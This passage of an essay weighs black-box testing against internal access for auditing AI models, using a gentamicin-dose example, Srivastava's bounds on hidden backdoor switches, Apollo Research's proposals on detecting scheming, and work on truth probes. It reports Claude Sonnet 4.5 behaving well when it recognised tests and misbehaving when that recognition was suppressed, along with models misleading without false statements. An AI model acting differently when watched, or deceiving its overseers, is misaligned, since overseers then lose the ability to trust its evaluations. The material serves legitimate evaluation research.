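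Most of this case for internal access therefore does not require anyone to understand what the numbers in a network mean. An auditor could agree with Ramsey and colleagues that no part of the network is its knowledge of gentamicin and still want the weights to calculate gradients. Evidence that gradient searches find more failures also does not show that people can read a particular fact from a model's activations.

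Developers have reasons to refuse internal access, because weights and trade secrets could leak and a thorough audit could expose faults that damage a company's reputation or make it legally liable. Casper and colleagues think the risk of leaks is manageable. They point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. They also describe internal access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, because auditors who have it can still have poor incentives.

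### What evaluators ask for

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, helped write the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. When announcing the paper, it argued that watching a model behave well gives less assurance than also understanding why it behaves that way. The reason matters most when checking for deception, because a model that behaves well only during tests will give the same test answers as one that always behaves well.

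Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that query-only tests have been valuable as a "precursory assessment" before a model's release, but calls for deeper access in evaluations of whether people could lose control of a model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that query-only methods "cannot access knowledge the model holds internally but does not express". This is nearly true by definition, so its practical importance depends on how much unexpressed knowledge models have, which researchers have tried to measure.

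In its next proposal, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research sought access to more than the finished model. The proposal addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Such a model might have revealed its goals halfway through training and stopped by the end, so Apollo asks for copies of the model saved during training, the training data, and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely.

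Part of this request is for more queries. An evaluator can write a fixed set of questions, and the developer can run them on each saved copy of the model and return the answers without sharing the weights. If a tendency shows up in an early copy but not in the final one, the final test missed it because it was run too late, not because the evaluator lacked internal access.

Other proposals base the level of access on the stakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats timely query access as the minimum and suggests that high-stakes questions may require access to internals, training data or documentation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and that full internal access may suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessors. They hope to clarify a European Union code of practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators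 "appropriate" access but does not define the term. They also count time as a form of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have limited their evaluation even if they could see all of the model's internals.

### How many queries it takes to see a rare behaviour

The claim that testers miss rare failures has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a behaviour appears on a fraction ε of the inputs from which a tester draws at random. A single query misses it with probability 1 − ε, and m independent queries all miss it with probability

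(1 − ε)^m

If a behaviour appears on a fraction ε of inputs, a tester needs about ln(20)/ε queries, or roughly 3/ε, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears once in a thousand inputs, that is about 3,000 queries. If it appears once in a million, it is about three million, and a test with 100,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

Many errors are much easier to find. If a model gives the wrong dose of gentamicin for one in five wordings of the question, a tester who tries fourteen random wordings has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error. A tester who already suspects that the model has a particular fact wrong can ask about it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up among questions on every subject.

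A behaviour that appears once in a million inputs may do little harm if users encounter it equally rarely. The danger is greater when the inputs that cause it are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A driver in a snowy region would encounter snow on almost every trip.

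### Bounds for a tester without internal access

Srivastava models this with a hidden switch inside the network. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless certain inputs turn the switch on. The switch is on for at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use. L is the difference in average harm between having the switch on and off, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester has to estimate the average harm in real use.

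A passive tester draws m random test inputs and looks at the outputs. Srivastava proves that no method of turning those outputs into an estimate can guarantee an average error below

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The guarantee has to cover two models, a safe one and one with the switch. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's record system adds a header to some questions, and that a faulty model multiplies every drug dose by ten when it sees that header. The header appears in one in a million test questions but in one in ten questions from the hospital. The faulty model is always wrong when the header is present and never otherwise, so L is 1. With 100,000 test questions the bound is

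(0.1 × 1 / 4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

The true error rates at the hospital are zero for the safe model and 10 per cent for the faulty one. Nine times out of ten, the test will not contain the header, and the two models will produce the same results. A tester who then guesses 5 per cent, halfway between the two rates, will be five points out for either model. The tester's estimate will therefore be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

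An adaptive tester chooses each query in light of the previous answers, and can use inputs from outside the test set. To make this skill useless, Srivastava imagines inputs that turn on the switch scattered so evenly among all possible inputs that every new query has the same chance ε of finding one. The bound is then

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this gives 0.000000225, about a hundred thousand times smaller than the bound for the passive tester. The bound is this small because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as they are in testing. The theorem shows that cleverness does not help a tester find triggers that follow no pattern, but it does not rule out a clever tester finding a fault that affects one question in ten. In the hospital example, a tester who had seen one of the hospital's forms could copy its header into the first query.

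Srivastava obtains a large gap for adaptive testers only by adding a secret key. Someone with the key can put a trigger into every real input, while a tester without it has almost no chance of producing one under certain standard cryptographic assumptions. This setup models sabotage rather than errors such as a wrong dose that a network learned from a web page, which involve no key.

### The tester with a probe

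Srivastava compares these testers with one who has a probe that reports whether the switch is on. The probe makes mistakes, but the tester knows how often. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of "on" cases it gets right plus the share of "off" cases it gets right, minus one, so a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

At the hospital, the switch is on for 10 per cent of questions. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both states has a quality of 0.8. It flags 18 per cent of the questions, 9 per cent correctly and 9 per cent by mistake. The tester can recover the true rate by subtracting the expected false-alarm rate and dividing by the quality: (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.10.

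To estimate the average harm to within a margin r, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava claims that it is enough to have

18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from the test set. For a quality of 0.8, a margin of five percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 61,700 of each. The rarity of the trigger in testing, ε, does not appear in the formula, which is why Srivastava concludes that internal access avoids the barrier that query-only testers face.

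The comparison gives the tester with the probe a second advantage, because only that tester may see inputs from real use. A query-only tester with the same inputs could send them to the model, grade the answers and average the grades. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result on averages that Srivastava also uses, 738 graded answers would be enough for the same margin and chance of failure, which is less than one eightieth of the sample claimed for the tester with the probe. Srivastava also allows samples that only approximate real use, which adds some error, but a query-only tester could use those as well.

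The argument for the figure of 61,700 also contains a mistake. The tester has to estimate the average harm in each state of the switch from questions that the probe has partly missorted, and the paper's formulas for this do not generally work. In the hospital example, half of the flagged answers and about 1.2 per cent of the others are wrong. Even with unlimited samples from the hospital, the formulas give an estimated error rate of 1.2 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. The tester would get the true rate by averaging all the graded answers and ignoring the probe.

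Without samples from real use, the probe does not help much, because it can report only on the input that the model is processing. In a test of 100,000 questions, there is a 90 per cent chance that none contains the header, and even a perfect probe would then report "off" every time. To need fewer than 3/ε queries, a tester would have to find the switch in the weights or use gradients to search for inputs that turn it on. Casper and colleagues recommend tools of both kinds, but the theorems do not address whether they would succeed. The theorems also assume a working probe. Training one usually requires examples of the switch on and off, and anyone with those examples would already have found the fault.

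All these bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden switches. The bounds also assume that the switch leaves no trace in the model's outputs while it is off. A real fault may be detectable through small errors on related questions, such as the total dose for a 70-kilogram patient.

### Showing that something is absent

Testers can use queries to show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails to display one may still have it. Internal access appeals partly because it might let testers rule an ability out. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone who thoroughly understood a model's computations could find evidence that a whole class of failures does not occur. Researchers have thoroughly analyzed how networks perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe extending these analyses to larger systems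 as an open challenge.

Less complete tools can miss distinctions that a model makes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states that every evaluator, whether a person, a program or a probe, treats some inputs as the same, and that its verdict cannot depend on a difference it does not register. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations must differ between them, but the model may also distinguish inputs that get the same reading. For example, a probe that reports only whether a model represents a dose as safe or dangerous would give the same reading for 17 and 25 milligrams per kilogram. An auditor could not conclude from this that the model treats the two figures alike.

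The same limit applies to the test for political bias. Casper and colleagues require that no classifier be able to recover the user's politics from the activations. An auditor who trains one classifier and sees it fail has shown much less, because the information may be present in a form that classifier cannot use. A second tool helps if it distinguishes inputs that the first treats as the same.

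Better tools may not always be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can detect certain planted behaviours, even with access to the complete weights. The proof applies to certain training methods that are much simpler than those used for language models.

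## The view that testing and retraining are enough

On this view, people can find out what a model has learned, and correct it, without looking inside. Testers send inputs and compare the outputs with the ones they want, and developers train the model further where it fails. A hospital whose model wrongly gives the dose of gentamicin as 17 milligrams per kilogram would need only good test questions to find the error and a way to retrain the model.

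### Judging a system by its effects

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms through their inputs and outputs, replied to Casper and colleagues on her blog in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She discussed five limitations that they attribute to such audits, agreeing that three exist but denying that these are flaws.

Casper and colleagues argued that testers miss unusual inputs because they have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil answered that her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people, rather than invented inputs. She considers this more thorough, and thinks even the people who wrote an algorithm cannot understand it.

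She accepted that auditors who can only query a system cannot study its components separately and learn little about how to repair it. She thought an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, for example whether a health company's algorithm treats black patients badly, and other people should find out where. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that someone could fix.

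O'Neil said that a system's reasoning does not matter if it consistently passes a battery of tests. She was replying to the objection that a system can pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way. She also agreed that methods for explaining an algorithm's decisions are unreliable. She thinks nearly all such explanations are nonsense and recommends measuring harm instead.

This division of labour suits a regulator who has to decide whether an insurer treats people fairly. The hospital also has to correct the dose, and O'Neil does not say in her reply whether engineers can do that without examining the model's internals. Her method also needs a record of past cases. An auditor can test a new model on old questions, but these will not include the questions that people ask only because the new model can do more.

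Records can also contain the same error as the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained a small network to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They left many deaths among women farmers over 65 out of the training records, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network learned to underestimate this group's risk, so that a true risk of 50 per cent would appear as about 17 per cent. An auditor who checked its predictions against the same records would have found nothing wrong.

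Queries could still expose the error. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, with a calculation tool, looked for groups whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics. It had the network's weights in three runs and only the network's predictions in another three, and it found the women farmers in all six.

### Belief as a disposition

O'Neil's argument is practical, but some philosophers have a more basic reason to judge a system from outside. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and respond in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists some typical dispositions: to agree with the statement, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept its implications once someone points them out, and to rely on it when planning. It also describes Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer.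 It seems natural to say he believes that tax forms are due on April 15, whatever is in his head.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) developed a related view. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's account, a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of this kind includes that belief. A lectern does not count as having beliefs, because treating it as an agent that wants to stay put only predicts what everyone already knew it would do.

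Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something if they did not notice that many different finger movements and sounds amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors. A person who could calculate every activation in a language model might similarly overlook that its answers about gentamicin, its total doses and its draft prescriptions all fit the belief that the figure is 17. On this account, it doesn't matter whether that belief is a separate part of the network, so the storage problem that Ramsey and colleagues raised does not arise.

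If believing is nothing more than having certain dispositions, someone who knew all of a model's dispositions would have nothing left to inspect. But dispositions include what the model would do in situations that never arise, and a test covers only some situations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of twenty tokens. Two models can give the same answers to a million test questions and different answers to others, and on the dispositional view they may then have different beliefs.

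Testers assume that models behave regularly enough for the tested cases to represent the rest. This assumption can fail when the test itself affects behaviour. The *Belief* entry gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can say that he would speak up if the political climate changed, but an interviewer in 1937 could not change the climate to check.

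*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a comparable case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers altered its activations by subtracting a direction associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. More realistic tests might have revealed this misbehaviour, but the DeepMind team considers them very difficult to build. The intervention may also have had side effects that contributed to the 8 per cent figure, and the team acknowledges that ruling these out is a core difficulty.

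A dispositionalist can accept evidence from inside a system. Solubility is a disposition, but a chemist can predict from a crystal's structure that it would dissolve in water. Dennett himself thought that rich behaviour places severe limits on what a system can be like inside. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank. If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, its internal organisation would suit fewer and fewer other uses. The dispositional account defines belief in terms of behaviour, but it does not follow that testing is always the best way to find out what a system believes.

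### Designing behavioural tests

Because nobody can try every input, a tester must choose questions that check different dispositions. A paraphrase set contains many wordings of a question about one fact. For gentamicin, it might include a formal question, one with a nurse's abbreviations, one in Spanish and one that assumes the figure is 17. The tester asks each question several times, since answers can vary, and records which wordings produce wrong answers.

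Testers can also change one detail of an input and keep everything else the same. At 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, raising the patient's weight from 70 to 80 kilograms should raise a single dose from 119 to 136 milligrams, while changing the patient's name should not affect the dose. If the name does affect it, the model is relying on something irrelevant, and testers can discover this without inspecting its activations.

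Tests of implications check whether the model uses the fact as well as stating it. The tester can ask for the 70-kilogram patient's daily total, which is 357 milligrams at three doses a day. The tester can also describe a nurse who has drawn up 1,190 milligrams for one dose and ask whether the nurse should give it. A wrong total may come from bad arithmetic, so the tester should ask again with the figure of 1.7 in the prompt. If the model then gets the total right, it probably recalled the wrong dose the first time.

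After a repair, a regression test repeats the old questions to find out whether the repair broke anything. Programmers do this with ordinary software, and a reader of O'Neil's post compared her approach to test-driven development, in which the tests ignore how a program works inside. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on twenty wordings of the gentamicin question and gets these invented results:

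| Questions | Right before retraining | Right after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wordings used in retraining | 4 | 20 |
| 20 new wordings | 4 | 13 |
| 20 total doses for gentamicin | 3 | 6 |
| 100 doses of other antibiotics | 96 | 88 |

The correction appears complete in the first row, but the next two rows show that it carried over only partly to new wordings and hardly at all to calculations, and the last shows that it damaged other knowledge. The hospital could retrain on more varied material, for example by synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses many generated documents that treat the right dose as established. It would then need new test questions, because any question used to guide the retraining is no longer an independent test. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. By the 3/ε calculation for rare behaviours, 1,000 correct answers to random questions are compatible with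 an error rate of about 3 in 1,000.

### A blinded audit through queries

The farmer example used simulated patients and one planted bias. For a larger test, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on 25 facts about each patient. One model of each kind predicted death within six months, and another predicted death or dependency at six months. They kept these eight as the clean models and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

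The models' predictions are log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. If f(x) is a clean model's prediction for patient x, the flawed copy gives

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

where δ is one of three kinds of flaw:

- **Under-predicted subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. This turns a predicted risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent.
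- **Reversed risk factor.** δ is −2(f(x) − f(r)), where r is the same patient with the factor set to its reference value. If drowsiness adds 1 to the log-odds in the clean model, it subtracts 1 in the flawed copy.
- **Implausible step.** δ is +1 or −1 for everyone above a cut-off, such as all patients over 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run calculations that called the model's prediction function, but it had no access to the model's internals or any patient records. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

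Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. Its three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 99 per cent. It missed only the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote also used only queries and found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Its success is further evidence that queries were enough to find these flaws, but not that a language model is needed to choose the queries.

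Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 655 (60 per cent) failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. When they looked more closely, they found that 412 of the failed reports described effects that were present but smaller than the check required, and 79 described effects that held only for some patients. They could not find the effects described in the remaining 164.

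Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help someone who knew that a model was faulty. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs. A hospital with an unfamiliar model would have to check each report, although it could do so with further queries.

An accurate description of a model may also include relationships that do not hold in patients. Astra identified 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs. Checking whether the relationships were true required new data, because queries showed only what the models had learned.

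Seeing the weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, Astra's descriptions reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation in predictions with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them. Liu and Yang's earlier study found a similar result with simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights.

Repair was harder than detection in the earlier study. Liu and Yang told Astra which subgroup was wrong and asked it to raise that group's log-odds by 1.6 without affecting other patients. Astra's edits to the weights, made with the calculation tool, raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but shifted those of other patients by 0.2 on average. Ordinary gradient fine-tuning, which does not require interpreting the weights, raised the group's log-odds by 1.2 and shifted those of other patients by 0.1. The study tested only one small network.

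Language models are much harder to test than these models, which have only 25 inputs. A tester can examine all 300 pairs of those inputs and all 2,300 groups of three. The output is a precise number, so a tester can see small changes that might not be noticeable in a language model's text. One planted reversal affected only 1 per cent of patients, but Astra found it every time because "unconscious" was a listed input that it could switch on at will. Nobody has such a list for a language model, in which a fault might depend on a phrase or a header from a hospital's record system. Most of the planted flaws were also large, and Liu and Yang point out that their study does not show what an auditor would find without being told which kinds of problem to look for.

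### The record of research on internals

The case for testing also depends on how useful it is to inspect a model's internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the neurons and groups of neurons that carry out particular tasks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that more than a decade of this work and millions of dollars have produced almost no useful results. They compare the approach to predicting the weather by following individual molecules. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights can take up terabytes, to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where failures often occur.

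They give several examples of results that seemed promising at first but proved less reliable. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's decision, but in a 2020 study some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task, and the neurons they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

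Sparse autoencoders provide the most detailed evidence. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind deprioritised research on them after testing whether they could help detect harmful requests. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about twenty features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the features that the researchers had built into artificial data.

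None of this shows that testing outputs is enough. In the DeepMind experiment, the method that beat the autoencoders was a linear probe, which also reads activations, and it performed almost perfectly even on the new jailbreaks. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to one way of studying internals but favour another, representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activation across many neurons without explaining each one.

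*The limited upside of interpretability* comes closer to a general case for testing. It argues that the most efficient way to predict how a complex agent will behave in an environment is usually to run it in that exact environment. But for a hospital's model, that environment is the hospital, where a wrong dose can harm a patient before anyone records the error. A trial run has to change the environment to avoid that harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised such a change.

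By late 2025 the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, but it still worked on internals. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probes and steering, and judging them by whether they solve a practical problem. It still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but prefers other tools for answering specific questions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours methods that quickly beat query-only testing over methods that produce understanding. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks dismissals of the field ignore its fast-growing number of successes. A fairer comparison would give testers the same faulty language models with and without internal tools, as researchers have done with AuditBench, a set of models with planted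 behaviours.

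## Whether models hold knowledge that their outputs do not show

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much knowledge language models hold but do not express. They scored possible answers to a question in two ways, from the model's output probabilities and from its activations, and checked which scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the scores from its activations separate them better.

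### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Rather than rely on a single answer, Gekhman and colleagues take a list of plausible answers and pair each right one with each wrong one. The model's knowledge of a fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked the right way / all pairs

Suppose that the list contains the right dose of gentamicin, 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, and four wrong ones, with these invented scores:

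| Answer | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The output probabilities rank 1.7 above two of the four wrong answers, so K is 0.5. The probe ranks it above all four, so K is 1. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

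K, the measure of knowledge in *Inside-Out*, depends only on the order of the scores given to candidate answers. One question in the paper asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Google's model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and its output probabilities ranked only three of eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge. But its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was 0.465, so if its scores are read as probabilities, the probe rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right.

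### The *Inside-Out* experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who married whom, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the right answer had not come up, the researchers added it to that model's answers to the question.

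The first of three external scores was the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the second adjusted this for the answer's length. The third was the probability that the model would judge a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question. The internal score came from a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. Its average advantage was 40 per cent in relative terms, as if K had risen from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage was only 14 per cent for Llama but 57 per cent for Gemma, and the researchers could not say why the models differed so much. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. (The paper also gives a figure of 7.2 per cent, where it spells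 out the exact conditions for such a case.)

In those cases the researchers supplied the right answer themselves, so the result concerns whether the model could recognise it. A student may pick the right option in a multiple-choice exam but be unable to answer the same question without the options. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers a model had produced, average accuracy rose to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent for the model's default answer. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the list had always included the right answer.

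*Inside-Out* also cannot show that a model stored these facts during training. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of what models know for rarely checking the models' training data. Even if a model's training data left out who a minor Polish politician married, a probe might rank the right name first because it is the most plausible Polish name on the list.

### What the probe may supply itself

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions with known answers. They kept the facts in these questions out of the test, so the probe could not have memorised the answers. But it could still have learned which patterns in the activations go with right answers, whereas the external scores involved no such training. A fairer comparison would use the same examples for both methods, for instance by also fine-tuning the model to judge proposed answers. Anthropic found in 2025 that asking a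 model whether its own statements were truthful was a strong way to detect lies, and that fine-tuning the model for honesty before asking worked better still.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the comparison with randomised labels that tests whether a probe has learned the task itself. They trained probes to predict whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or some other part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could do well on this control task only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

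| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate, but it could also memorise most of the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo has learned.

Two papers challenge selectivity as a way to judge probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why researchers should penalise memorisation at all, and recommends more complex probes because simple ones may miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the model, so it does not measure the probe's ability alone.

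*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not suit experiments in which the training and test items do not overlap and the probe is as simple as possible. *Inside-Out* nearly meets both conditions, so memorisation is a less serious concern there than the possibility that the probe relies on something visible in the text of the answers.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where a model's written answers predicted correctness better than its activations did. They asked models to write conclusions that followed from given premises, and trained probes on the models' activations to predict which conclusions were correct. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a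 model with 4 billion weights, the probe reached 0.82. A classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.95. The model often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, so fragments are unlikely to explain its results. But when the model had not produced the right answer, the researchers took it from a database, while all the wrong answers came from the model and may have included made-up names. Testing a classifier given only the questions and answers would show whether this difference affected the results. Villuri and colleagues list this kind of control among the steps that earlier work had not taken.

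Such controls have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer in 27 of 32 sets of four, and a selector that used only surface features did so in 24. That difference is too small to show whether the probe detected anything beyond surface features. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared its probes with a baseline built from word frequencies and text lengths, and concluded that surface properties could not explain the probes' results.

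### Probes for truth

If a probe could read from a model's activations which statements the model takes to be true, it would work as a lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt two such probes for the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They trained the first on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, then tested it on held-out scientific facts. It was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the test statements, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

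The probes had apparently learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in general. Levinstein and Herrmann expect better training data to help only up to a point. Training such a probe requires statements that are indisputably true or false, and the true ones are also the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that learned any of these properties would pass the test. If most web pages gave the dose of gentamicin as 17, a probe for what is commonly believed would rate 17 as true.

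The second probe, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Its training uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. It rewards the probe for giving the two statements probabilities that add up to one, and for being confident about which is true. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests it was right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, because it had usually learned to detect which statement in a pair contained a negation. They also point out a logical difficulty. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

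Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the same test of consistency as a probe for truth.

*Inside-Out* avoids the problem with negation because all the answers on a list respond to the same question in the same form. However, a probe's accuracy may still not show what the model has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels might extract 1.7 from a model that gives 17 in every answer, calculation and draft prescription. Someone who needed the right dose could use the probe's answer, even though it would be misleading as evidence of what the model had learned.

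Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Jacqueline Harding's account of representation, under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second requires intervening on the activations, as in the experiment on the network trained on Othello.

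Hidden knowledge does not clearly meet this second condition. If Gemma had made full use of the information that Volvo produces the B58, it would have answered "Volvo". It may have used the information for other purposes, since it ranked five of the eight pairs correctly when asked to judge proposed answers, compared with three when producing its own. Gemma could represent the fact without using it under Chalmers's information principle, but under his use principle someone would have to find a task in which the information affected what Gemma did.

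Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They think that tracking what is true may help a system predict text, and that experiments will have to decide whether models do so. But even a lie detector with a perfect probe for falsehood would miss some deception, because Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

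### How much the outputs already show

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They tested a model with 0.6 billion weights on 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the cases. The model answered yes every time, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

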